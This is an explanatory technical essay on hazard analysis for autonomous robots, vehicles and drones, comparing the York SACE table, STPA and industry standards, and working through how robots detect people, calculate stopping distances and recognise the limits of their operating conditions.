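The wording of the trigger determines whether the robot must be able to detect people. Suppose the developers had written "When the robot detects a person in its path, it shall keep a safe distance". A robot that never detects anyone would meet this requirement, so the requirement would not address row 5. If the trigger is that a person is in the path, the robot can meet the requirement only if it can detect people. The York guidance defines this type of requirement as one that applies when the system detects an event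 at its boundary, which could lead developers to make this mistake, but its own example avoids the problem by requiring a moving robot to sound a warning "when a person is present".

The requirements should describe behaviour that someone outside the system could observe. For example, Hawkins and colleagues require a driverless car to keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front suddenly brakes, but do not yet specify anything about the car's braking system. To calculate the distance, developers must make assumptions about how well both vehicles brake and how slippery the road is, and justify them in the safety case. They divide the requirement among components only later. For the delivery robot, this would mean deciding how small a person the sensors must detect, how close to the floor, and in how little light.

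Before moving on, the developers check that the requirements are unambiguous and sufficiently mitigate every hazardous scenario. Hawkins and colleagues recommend involving people who know how the system will operate, and suggest using simulation to show them the planned behaviour.

### Accidents as failures of control

STPA treats accidents as failures to control a system, which can happen even if every component works. Thomas (2018) illustrates this with Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw in 1993. The software checked the load on the landing gear and the wheel speed to prevent the braking devices from deploying in the air. The aircraft landed in a crosswind with one side touching down first, and its wheels skimmed over water on the runway. Although it was on the ground, the readings did not meet the software's conditions for braking. The wheel brakes did not engage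 for 4 seconds, and the reverse thrust did not engage for 9. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured.

Thomas emphasises that the software operated exactly as designed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. The situation resembles row 5 in the table, since the software's process model, or internal picture of the world, did not match reality. Thomas describes the process model as the controller's "beliefs" in his diagram of a control system.

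Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps. In the first, analysts agree on which losses to prevent, such as injuries, and which hazards could lead to them. The handbook defines a hazard more narrowly than most safety guidance does, as a system state that designers can prevent and that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. "The robot does not keep a safe distance from people" would count as a hazard, but someone kneeling in the corridor would not.

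In functional analysis, analysts who look only for failed functions may leave out a crash in which an aircraft flies into a hillside under full control, but with this definition STPA can include it. The handbook recommends starting with no more than about seven to ten broad hazards, because omissions are hard to spot in a long, detailed list.

The analysts then draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls the system, what commands they give and what feedback they receive. For the delivery robot, a facilities manager might decide where it is allowed to go. A staff member loads it and presses a button to dispatch it. The robot's onboard controller sends commands to the wheels and brakes and receives feedback from its sensors.

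### Asking four questions of every command

The analysts consider four ways each command, or control action, could cause a hazard, as listed in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020). The controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, or give it when it is harmful. The command may also come too early, too late or in the wrong order. Finally, it may stop too soon or continue too long. The entries below give examples for two of the delivery robot's commands.

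| Question | The onboard controller commands a stop | The loader dispatches the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hazardous not to give the command? | The robot drives into someone kneeling in its path | The robot stays parked across a fire exit |
| Is it hazardous to give the command? | The robot stops in a doorway that people need to use | The robot sets off with a long package sticking out at face height for people sitting down |
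| Is it hazardous too early, too late or out of order? | The robot brakes only after it has touched the person | The robot sets off while the loader's hand is still in the compartment |
| Is it hazardous if it stops too soon or continues too long? | The robot releases its brakes while the person is still there | Not applicable, because pressing the button is a single action |

Whether a command is hazardous depends on the circumstances. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on hazardous control actions, lists the possible contexts and checks the command in each. A command to open a train's doors has four contexts, since the train may be moving or stopped, and aligned with the platform or not. Opening the doors is clearly hazardous if the train is moving.

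This procedure is close to the York table and has a similar weakness: analysts can miss a capability the system needs if they don't think of the relevant variable. With only those two variables, keeping the doors shut always appears to do no harm beyond disrupting people's travel plans. If the analysts add whether there is a fire on board, keeping the doors shut on a stopped train may be more dangerous than opening them. The train would then need some way to recognise an emergency.

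### Working back to the causes

Once analysts know which commands could be unsafe, they ask why someone or something might give them. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes a diagram of a control loop that they can trace to look for causes. The controller's process model may be inconsistent, incomplete or wrong. Feedback may be missing, inaccurate or late. Another controller may give a conflicting command, or the environment may disturb the system more than the designers allowed for.

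The handbook gives a simple example of missing feedback. In some aircraft simulators, pilots brake so long and hard that the pedals break. This doesn't happen in the real aircraft, because its nose dips slightly as it stops, a movement the simulator doesn't reproduce. The best solution is to reprogram the simulator so that pilots know they have stopped, since stronger pedals would address the breakage but not the missing feedback.

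For the person kneeling in the corridor, the analysts might find that the robot's camera points above the person's head, that its images arrive too late, or that route-planning software can override a stop. Depending on the cause, the requirement may be a lower sensor, faster processing, or a rule that nothing overrides a stop while somebody is in the way.

Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, considers this the most difficult part of STPA because it relies heavily on engineers' knowledge and experience. He knows of no systematic method for doing it. He also cites a US government study that applied HAZOP and STPA to a system for keeping cars in the centre of their lane. The analysts found 113 hazardous malfunctions with HAZOP, by applying seven guide words to each of 24 functions, and more than 1,000 causal factors with STPA. These figures count different things, so they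 aren't directly comparable, but they suggest how much material a team may have to review.

### What each method finds

Both methods identify the two main problems with the delivery robot. It may fail to stop for someone it hasn't noticed, and it may stop where it blocks people's way.

The York table is better than STPA at separating what the robot knows from what it does. Analysts consider an unaware robot while filling in the table, whereas in STPA they may not consider the robot's beliefs until they look for causes. A hurried team using STPA could record "the robot does not stop" and assume that the brakes are at fault. The York method also makes analysts compare the robot's options, so they can see that steering round a person may be safer than stopping in front of them.

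STPA is better at finding problems with timing and duration. The York table has no row for a robot that stops too late or sets off again too soon, although analysts could find these problems by treating each as a separate decision point. STPA also draws attention to the person loading the robot. SACE covers only hazards related to autonomy and relies on developers' existing safety process for everything else. A team that used only the York method could therefore miss the trapped hand, although leaving it out isn't an error in the method.

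Neither method reliably finds things that nobody has included in the operating domain or the control structure. Downes and Chung encountered this problem when they applied HAZOP and STPA together to an unmanned aircraft. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, they argue that the standard STPA control loop doesn't suit mobile robots well because much depends on how the robots interact with things that other people control. They added other aircraft to the diagram.

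In Downes and Chung's scenario, a light aircraft and an unmanned aircraft are heading for the same landmark at the same altitude, and the light aircraft's pilot is unaware of the conflict. One row of their table covers the case where the unmanned aircraft takes no avoiding action because it doesn't detect the light aircraft. From this they derive requirements to avoid other aircraft by at least 500 feet horizontally and to do so without relying on air traffic control. These are good examples of safety-specific capabilities, but Downes and Chung had already put the light aircraft in the scenario.

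Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis is therefore useful preparation for both methods. There is limited evidence that either method finds more of these capabilities than a good discussion would. Hawkins and colleagues mostly illustrate SACE with short examples and leave fuller ones to future case studies.

### Checking against standards

Developers can compare their requirements with published checklists, which may include something they missed. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) lists objectives for a complete system under several headings. Three of these headings are especially relevant to capabilities outside the mission: interacting items, people and the environment.

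Interacting items are things outside the system that the designers intend or require to work with it, such as maintenance equipment. The Club asks developers to identify and understand those that affect safety, and to make sure that the interactions are safe and that the system stays safe if an item becomes unavailable or unreliable. For example, a technician may put the delivery robot into maintenance mode and forget to switch it back, or a building's lift system may wrongly report that a lift has arrived.

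The Club also points out that developers can overlook other copies of their own product. Two delivery robots may each behave safely alone but block a corridor because each is waiting for the other to pass. The University of York's *Controlling interactions with other systems* similarly warns that a system that is safe on its own can contribute to unsafe behaviour when it interacts with others.

The objectives on people cover everyone from operators and maintainers to bystanders. Developers must provide suitable ways for people to interact with the system, train its users and maintainers, and place only reasonable safety demands on them. They must also protect the system against people who want to make it misbehave. Besides hackers, these can include pedestrians and cyclists who position themselves to influence where a vehicle goes, an example the Club gives. Similarly, an office robot must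 still avoid someone who steps in front of it for fun.

Under the environment heading, developers must understand the surroundings in which people may use the system, even if these differ from the intended domain. This includes unexpected situations, such as a broken-down vehicle or emergency services. The system must also track what others are likely to do and what they could do in the worst case. In one of the Club's examples, fog may disable some of a vehicle's sensors without making the vehicle immediately unsafe, but one more failure could then cause an accident that the backup sensors should have prevented.

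These objectives are broad, and the Club acknowledges that they are based more on theory than on practice. It published a fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), with the same stated aim and scope. But as of May 2026, the web page of its *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still presented the third version, from 2022, as the group's published guidance.

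UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, provides more detailed guidance through lists of prompts for developers to consider when they write a safety case. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, report that safety cases have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since the standard appeared in 2020. A specific prompt is more likely than a broad objective to remind a developer of something they have forgotten. But, as with guide words, a long list may look complete when it isn't.

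### Checking against incidents

Records of real incidents can reveal gaps that neither developers nor standards writers anticipated. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the scenarios with data from systems already in operation, to check for situations the scenarios don't cover. The Safety Critical Systems Club recommends looking at near misses and unusual behaviour as well as accidents. It notes that a fleet of driverless cars could cover thousands or even millions of miles a day, which may produce too much data to analyse in full. Developers could take a random sample or concentrate on vehicles that have been to unusual places.

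A new type of robot has no incident history, so its developers must learn from incidents involving other machines. The Warsaw crash has an obvious lesson for aircraft designers, but it also raises a question about the delivery robot. If the robot relies on a weight sensor to tell whether someone has removed a package, what will it do when the package is very light?

The robot's records may omit the most important incidents. If it passes a few centimetres from someone's hand without detecting the person, its log will show an uneventful delivery. To find missed detections, developers would need another source, such as security cameras or staff reports. Otherwise, they may see few near misses in the data and conclude that the robot detects people reliably.

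### Build, restrict, supervise or don't deploy

For each requirement, developers can build the capability, restrict the operating domain so that the system doesn't need it, or rely on a person to provide it. If none of these is good enough, they shouldn't deploy the system.

Suppose the delivery robot must avoid people kneeling in corridors. Building this capability might mean adding a sensor near the floor, then showing that it detects people in different postures, clothing and lighting. The robot can then work in the widest range of places, but the new function can itself go wrong.

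The office could instead restrict the robot to a service corridor that people can't enter while it is running. The Docklands Light Railway takes this approach on a larger scale, and McDermid and colleagues report that such systems have good safety records. But if staff prop open the corridor door, the restriction no longer protects them, and the robot will again need to detect them.

Restrictions can also be temporary. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed. It may continue at low speed, using its short-range sensors, until it has taken its passengers somewhere safe. Developers can restrict what the system does as well as where and how fast it does it. When a self-driving car reaches emergency roadworks, for example, it could slow down and keep driving itself. It could also keep its normal speed but only steer within its lane,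 leaving the rest to the driver, or it could apply both restrictions. Each strategy requires the car to recognise the roadworks, so restricting one capability may create a need for another.

Relying on a person is sensible if the task suits them. The person who loads the delivery robot is already beside it and can easily check that a package is secure, but asking them to watch the robot all day and stop it before it hits someone would be much less reasonable. Stating in the safety case that the operator will intervene does not by itself satisfy a requirement that the robot can't meet. The Safety Critical Systems Club says that developers should take account of people's reliability, speed and attention, and should demand less of the general public than of trained staff.

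The decision not to deploy depends on what counts as sufficiently safe, which people disagree about. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission public consultation on driverless cars that offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won majority support. Developers still have to set a standard before they assess the remaining risk, because otherwise they may be tempted to choose one that their system already meets. If the delivery robot can't reliably detect people on the floor, and the office can't keep them out of its way or provide adequate supervision, someone should carry the packages by hand.

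## Detecting and avoiding people and objects outside the mission

To avoid someone kneeling on the floor of a corridor, a delivery robot has to sense that something is there, classify it, predict where it will go, decide what to do, and then brake or steer. Each step depends on the results of the one before.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Light, laser reflections, echoes | Images and distance measurements | Laser light passes through a glass door, or a shelf hides a person |
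| Classify | Images and distance measurements | Labelled objects with positions and sizes | The software labels a crouching child as a box |
| Predict | Labels, positions and recent movements | Likely paths over the next few seconds | The "box" has a predicted speed of zero, but the child stands up and runs |
| Decide | Likely paths, and the robot's own route and speed | A command to continue, slow down, stop or go round | The command to stop comes too late |
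| Brake or steer | The command | A change of speed or direction | The wheels slip on a wet floor |

An error in an early step can cause a collision even if every later step works as designed. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out that the decision-making software has nothing against which to check the "world model" (their term for what STPA calls a process model).

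A robot's model of its surroundings never matches them exactly. Its sensors have limited resolution, and its information is always slightly old because processing takes time. Molloy and McDermid use the term "hazardous internal system state" only for a significant mismatch. The robot is probably safe if its model places a wall two centimetres too far away, but not if the model omits a person.

Developers usually combine several types of sensor so that each compensates for the others' weaknesses. Cameras capture a lot of detail cheaply, but they measure distance poorly and work badly in dim light or in scenes with both bright sun and deep shadow. Lidar and radar measure distance directly. Complete camera failures are now rare, according to Molloy and McDermid, but manufacturers have less control over intermittent faults, some of which are hard for software to recognise while the system is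 running.

### Glass and shared blind spots

Having several sensors helps less if they all miss the same object. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago and shattered it. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026), the company said it knew of no injuries. It later said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. Two days after the crash, a Coco Robotics robot hit another shelter in the city.

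A laser range-finder measures distance by timing how long a pulse of light takes to return. Glass lets much of the light through and reflects some of the rest away from the sensor, so the sensor may instead measure the distance to whatever is behind the glass. Jiang, Miyagusuku and colleagues point out in *Glass Confidence Maps Building Based on Neural Networks Using Laser Range-finders* that these sensors detect glass only at certain angles, whereas most systems that use them to work out a robot's position assume that objects are detectable from any angle. Cameras have a similar problem because an image of a clean pane mostly shows what is behind it.

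Suppose each of three sensors misses an obstacle 10% of the time. All three will miss the same obstacle 0.1% of the time if their misses are independent, but close to 10% of the time if they miss for the same reason, such as because the obstacle is transparent. Developers who multiply the three rates without checking for a shared cause could underestimate the combined miss rate by a factor of about 100.

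In the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the delivery robots' collisions to the "edge cases" of self-driving cars, which developers and simulators haven't yet modelled. He says that millions of things can go wrong on a pavement and are hard to predict. This is true of pavements in general, but glass is a familiar problem. MiR's *Obstacle detection*, a manual page for an industrial mobile robot, warns that the robot can't reliably detect glass walls, open pits or descending staircases.

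Serve Robotics changed how its robots operate near bus shelters while it updated their software and hardware. This restriction is a sensible stopgap because shelters stay in one place and the company can map them, but it would be less useful for a glass door that someone has just closed.

### Why children need a class of their own

Once the sensors detect something, the robot has to classify it, and many systems use neural networks to do this. Molloy and McDermid describe two basic errors: a false positive, where the network reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and a false negative, where it misses an obstacle and treats that part of the scene as clear.

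A network can also detect an object but give it the wrong label. The label affects the prediction of how the object will move, since people, bicycles and litter bins move differently. Molloy and McDermid cite this kind of error as one factor in the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian.

A system with a single class for "person" will tend to predict that a child will move like a typical adult. But a child is more likely to run into the robot's path without looking, and is more easily hurt. Children are also harder to detect, because a child half as tall and half as wide as an adult fills a quarter as much of the image at the same distance.

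Developers could add a separate class for children, or they could make the robot as careful around adults as it would be around a child. A separate class lets the robot move faster when only adults are present, but it adds the risk that the network may misclassify a child as an adult. A reasonable compromise is to treat a person as an adult only when the evidence is strong. The robot would lose little time this way in an office, but in a school it would make sense to assume that everyone is a child.

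Strong evidence is hard to define, though. A network may assign a 93% probability to an object being a pedestrian, but Molloy and McDermid warn that such figures are often not statistically robust. Networks also tend to be overconfident about things that were rare in their training data. If the data contained few crouching children, a rule such as "stop if the probability of a person is above 50%" may fail when the robot encounters one.

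Better classification can't help a robot detect a person hidden from its sensors. If a shelf hides someone at the end of an aisle, the robot could take the corner wide to see them sooner, or receive images from a wall camera. Otherwise, it has to approach slowly enough to stop when the person appears.

### How stopping distance limits speed

The distance a robot needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

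where *v* is its speed, *t* is its reaction time and *a* is its deceleration when braking. The reaction time starts when the person comes into view and ends when the brakes take effect, so it includes sensing, classification, prediction and decision. During this time, the robot continues at full speed and covers a distance of *vt*. The other term is the distance it covers while braking.

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, with a reaction time of 0.4 s and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.60 m before it starts braking and another 0.75 m while braking, so it needs 1.35 m to stop. The table shows how this distance changes with conditions.

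| Situation | Reacting | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 1.35 m |
| Reaction time halved, to 0.2 s | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 1.05 m |
| Deceleration halved, on a wet floor | 0.60 m | 1.50 m | 2.10 m |
| Speed halved, to 0.75 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.19 m | 0.49 m |

Suppose a corner hides people until they are 1.0 m away. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would hit a person standing there. Setting *d* to 1.0 m and solving for *v* gives a maximum speed of about 1.2 m/s, which leaves no safety margin.

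That calculation assumes the person is standing still. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, they also cover some of the distance between them. The robot takes *t* + *v*/*a* seconds to stop, so the two together need

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

where *w* is the person's walking speed. With the same corner, the robot's maximum speed falls to about 0.3 m/s. Few offices would accept a robot that crawls round every corner at that speed. The developers could argue that the person will stop too, or that someone who walks into a stationary robot is unlikely to suffer much harm, but they would need to justify this for a person who is looking at a phone or can't see.

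If faster software cut the reaction time to 0.17 s, the robot could approach the corner at 1.5 m/s and still stop for a stationary person. But if the corner hides people until they are 0.7 m away, no software could be fast enough at that speed, because braking alone takes 0.75 m. The developers would have to reduce the speed, fit better brakes or improve the view around the corner.

The same formula sets a minimum range for the sensors. If a sensor reliably detects a person's leg only within 1 m, the robot can't safely travel at 1.5 m/s, even in an open corridor. The sensors also need to detect people who appear close to the robot. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) reports that many safety-critical interactions occur within half a metre of the robot's body, where dropped tools, cables and human limbs can appear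 unexpectedly. To stop within half a metre, the delivery robot would have to travel at less than 0.8 m/s.

### Protective fields on industrial trucks

Driverless trucks in factories and warehouses can avoid people without classifying them. The international standard for these trucks, ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), defines a "virtual bumper" as protective equipment that monitors one or more zones around a truck without physical contact. If something enters a zone, the equipment sends a signal that can make the truck stop, slow down or change course, whereas an ordinary bumper reacts only after touching something.

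A laser scanner typically provides the virtual bumper. The developers define a protective field in front of the truck, and the truck stops if the scanner detects anything inside it, whether an adult, a child or a cardboard box. The field must be at least as long as the stopping distance, so a truck with the delivery robot's brakes would need a field of at least 1.35 m at 1.5 m/s but only 0.49 m at half that speed. Many trucks switch between fields as they speed up, slow down or turn, because a field long enough for top speed would stop the truck too far from any wall it needed to approach.

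The field must also be wide enough to cover the truck's path, which ISO defines as the whole area that the truck sweeps with its load and any trailers. If the field is only as wide as the truck, a person standing beside the route may be outside the field but still in the way of an overhanging pallet.

Because this method leaves out classification and prediction, it avoids their errors, and engineers can check it with simple test objects. But it depends on what the scanner detects. According to MiR, the safety scanners on its robot measure a flat plane 200 mm above the ground and can only detect objects that cross it. They usually detect a standing person's shins, but they may miss the outstretched arm of someone lying on the floor, or a shelf that sticks out at chest height. Strong direct light can also make them detect obstacles that aren't there.

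The ISO standard therefore has a mandatory annex on preparing the places where trucks operate, in addition to covering the detection of people in a truck's path and tests for it. It distinguishes confined zones, which nobody is supposed to enter, from restricted zones, which are closed to unauthorised people. It doesn't cover the additional hazards of trucks in public zones, which are open to people without training, instruction or awareness of the trucks. Evidence that a truck meets the standard in a warehouse therefore wouldn't be enough for a café, where a child might lie down in front of it. For public zones, ISO refers developers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots whose draft the Bristol team set out to improve.

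### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will impose a similar choice between keeping people away and detecting them when it replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement.

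Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. If the risk assessment shows that one of these measures isn't enough, the manufacturer must provide both. The devices need to detect an obstacle only if it could endanger people or domestic animals, or make the machine unsafe to operate. A robot mower would therefore have to detect a cat but not necessarily a hedgehog, because hedgehogs are wild animals.

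The rule on detection doesn't specify a minimum obstacle size, a distance or a success rate. This allows for different machines and sensors, but manufacturers have to settle the most difficult questions in their own risk assessments. A developer who forgets that people may lie on the floor could conclude that a scanner at shin height is enough.

A machine with a remote supervisor still needs to detect people and objects itself. A European Union regulation limits the supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. The machine must continue to perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out the supervisor's commands. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design automatic charging to prevent collisions with people on the way to the charging station, a trip that isn't part of most machines' missions.

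Manufacturers that use machine learning to detect people face some uncertainty about EU requirements. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the affected technology. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the detailed requirements, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until the new rules are in place, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply. The general duty to fence off the machine or detect people will apply in the meantime.

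### Pedestrians and automated road vehicles

The Machinery Regulation excludes most road vehicles, which have their own legislation and also need a different method. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop. If it stopped for anything within a protective field of that length, parked cars and people on the pavement would halt it on almost every street. It therefore has to classify what it detects and predict which objects will enter its path. Molloy and McDermid explain that this perception becomes safety-critical at the levels of automation where the driver no longer has to watch the road.

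Perfect detection wouldn't prevent every collision. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead of the car and stays in its path. Even if the car detects her immediately and brakes as hard as it can, it will hit her at about 32 km/h. It could have stopped in time from 41 km/h. To avoid hitting her, the car would have had to slow down before she appeared, because parked vans can hide people. The office corner poses the same problem, but here there is much less time and much more energy.

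At higher speeds, a car may be able to avoid a pedestrian in less distance by steering than by braking. Once it has reacted, a car needs about 55 m to brake from 100 km/h. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it can move 2 m to one side within about 25 m. At 30 km/h, braking takes about 5 m, while the same swerve takes more than 7 m. But a swerve is safe only if the space beside the car is empty, and the pedestrian may jump the same way. The car needs better sensing to steer safely than to brake, because it has to check more of its surroundings and rely more on its predictions.

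A published detection rate for individual images is a poor guide to how well a car protects pedestrians, because misses tend to occur together. A network that fails to detect a person in dark clothes at night may keep failing until the car is too close to stop. If misses were independent, a system that detects 90% of pedestrians in test images would have a one in ten billion chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive images. A more useful measure is how often the system detects a person while there is still enough distance to stop, with separate results for children, darkness and partly hidden people.

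The results may also go out of date. Molloy and McDermid point out that a manufacturer can change a car's software overnight with an over-the-air update. An update that improves average performance could make detection worse for a small group, such as wheelchair users, so the manufacturer needs to repeat the tests for each group.

### Detect-and-avoid on drones

A drone has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, but it must still avoid them. It may not be able to stop, and even if it can hover, stopping doesn't help when another aircraft is flying towards it, so it has to move out of the way.

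Suppose a hovering drone must stay 500 feet (about 152 m) from a light aircraft, the horizontal distance in Downes and Chung's requirement. Moving sideways at 15 m/s, it needs about 10 seconds to cover that distance, plus perhaps 3 seconds to detect the aircraft and decide what to do. An aircraft flying at 60 m/s will cover nearly 800 m in that time. At that range, a fuselage just over a metre wide would span only about three pixels in a high-definition camera with a 60-degree field of view. The drone could use a camera with a narrower view or carry radar, but these take up weight and power that it needs for its mission. Many aircraft broadcast their positions, which makes them much easier to detect, but a drone that relies on these broadcasts will miss any aircraft that doesn't send them.

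Engineers measure the benefit of a detect-and-avoid system with a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{collision risk with the system}}{\text{collision risk without the system}}$$

A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every collision, a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it makes collisions more likely. Actual collisions are rare, so engineers usually simulate many encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

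Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision when the drone takes no action. With the system switched on, the drone fails to prevent 120 of these. It also causes 30 new ones by turning towards aircraft that would have passed safely. The risk ratio is (120 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.15. The 30 new near collisions matter to the designers because more sensitive detection might prevent more of the 120 but also cause more unnecessary manoeuvres.

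The ratio combines errors from every step, from sensing to steering. If the sensors miss 20% of the aircraft that would otherwise come too close, the ratio can't fall below 0.2, however well the drone manoeuvres. The ratio also depends on the choice of encounters. If every aircraft in a simulation broadcasts its position, the ratio doesn't measure how well the drone avoids a glider that doesn't broadcast.

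A low ratio doesn't guarantee few collisions. If an operator with a ratio of 0.15 moves its drones to a place with ten times as many dangerous encounters, it can expect 1.5 times as many near collisions as it would have had in the original place without the system. A regulator therefore needs to know how busy the airspace is as well as how good the system is.

### Farm robots and people hidden by crops

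Farm robots face several of these difficulties at once. They work on uneven, slippery ground, often among pickers who kneel or bend between rows of plants. The University of York's *MEdium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)*, a project on robots that assist fruit pickers, reports that agricultural workers make up 1% of the UK workforce but suffer 20% of workplace deaths. These deaths have many causes, so the figures don't measure how many lives better detection could save, but they suggest that a new moving machine needs careful control.

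A simple protective field works badly among crops because leaves and stems keep entering it. A robot that ignores leaves has to tell a leaf from a hand, and it may make mistakes. Developers cannot fence off the robot if it has to work alongside pickers, so they have to rely on classification, supported by a low speed and perhaps a soft bumper in case the classification fails.

Suppose the delivery robot, with the same wheels and brakes, drove between rows of strawberries where foliage could hide a picker until she was half a metre away. If mud halved its braking deceleration to 0.75 m/s², the robot could travel at no more than about 0.6 m/s and still stop in time. Even that speed would be too fast if she reached out from between the plants directly in front of the robot.

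In the UK, the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) has developed a sequence of tests that examines parts of this chain separately. A robot must pass an off-line test of detection and tracking before it can take the live test in ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure* (2025). The live test involves real people in a controlled outdoor setting with a straight path 10 to 20 m long, such as a strawberry polytunnel. It covers only detection rates, and an independent observer marks the robot's responses as correct or incorrect.

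A robot that passes the live detection test can go on to the test in ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), which checks whether it detects, locates and responds to people and other obstacles, how quickly it responds, and whether it stops safely. Running the detection test first protects the volunteers, because a robot that can't detect people isn't tested on whether it stops for them. It also helps developers find faults. If a robot passes the first test but hits an obstacle in the second under similar conditions, they can start by checking its decisions and brakes.

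A robot that detects a person in all of 30 independent trials could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 trials with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to similar conditions. A robot that detected every volunteer in April may have a much poorer view of a picker in June, when the strawberry plants have grown. The developers should repeat the tests when the foliage is thickest, or base the robot's speed on its shortest detection range at any time in the season.

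## Recognising the limits of conditions, health and authority

A farm robot that slows down where leaves hide the pickers has to work out how far away it can detect people, which its mission of carrying strawberries never requires. While the plants are short and the sensors are clean, a robot that can't do this will carry just as many strawberries as one that can. A system can also perform its mission without being able to notice that the weather has become too bad, that a brake has weakened, or that nobody has authorised the next action, so it can lack all of these abilities for months before anyone finds out.

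### Why some boundaries are hard to sense

A driverless shuttle that may use only certain streets can check its position against a map. The boundary is fixed, so the shuttle can measure its distance from it and turn round before crossing it. If the shuttle's position estimate could be wrong by 5 m, the developers can draw the boundary 5 m further in.

Weather boundaries are rarely so definite. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot whose operating domain includes rain but not snow. As the temperature falls, heavy rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot can't tell when it has left its domain. The developers never decided whether the domain includes sleet, so a better sensor wouldn't solve this. They would do better to ask why snow is a problem. If the problem is that the wheels lose their grip, the robot can measure wheel slip in any weather.

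| Limit | What the system can measure | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the mapped area | Its own position | Position errors of a few metres |
| Strong wind, for a drone | Wind speed | Gusts between readings |
| Thickening fog | The distance at which it detects known objects | No sharp edge, and an empty road offers nothing to detect |
| Flooded road | The extent of the water's surface | The surface hides the depth |
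| Roadworks on a motorway | Cones and signs | The map still shows an ordinary motorway |

Limits can also depend on one another. Hawkins and colleagues mention a vehicle that can drive through fog only in daytime, with at least 10 m of visibility and at less than 60 mph. Applied separately, these limits would allow it to drive at 59 mph with 10 m of visibility. At that speed, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², it would need more than 60 m to stop. It would have to slow to about 20 mph to stop within 10 m, but could drive at about 52 mph with 50 m of visibility. Unless it has radar that works through the fog, the vehicle has to keep measuring visibility and adjust its speed limit to match.

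A system may also leave its operating domain before it can react. A flash flood can surround a car without warning, and a storm can blow a drone out to sea, where it loses contact with its base station. If the drone normally lands when it loses contact, it needs to recognise that it is over water. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask developers to describe how conditions outside the domain differ from those inside, then analyse the scenarios that could result.

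### Proxies, margins and hesitation at the boundary

If a system can't sense a limit directly, it has to use a proxy, a measurement that tends to change with the thing that matters. In one of the York examples, a car's operating domain sets a maximum rainfall intensity. The car has no rain gauge, but it has a sensor that controls the windscreen wipers, so the developers treat the wipers' rapid setting as the limit. The wipers reach that setting in lighter rain than the domain allows, so the error is on the safe side. The same proxy would be a poor guide to flooding, because water can stay in a dip in the road after the rain has stopped.

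Developers can also simplify a boundary and add a margin. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h might use a single limit of 12 km/h. The margin allows for noisy or late readings, but it may not rule out strong gusts if the limit applies to the average wind speed. A day with an average of 10 km/h and gusts of 25 km/h would be within the limit, even though the gusts are too strong for the drone.

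Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine what happens when the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case, the system could recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it, or report one that isn't there. It could also keep its conclusion too briefly or too long. If visibility drifts between 48 m and 52 m, a car that requires at least 50 m could switch its autonomous mode on and off every few seconds. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using different thresholds for leaving and returning. The car might leave its domain when visibility falls below 50 m, but return only after visibility has stayed above 70 m for two minutes.

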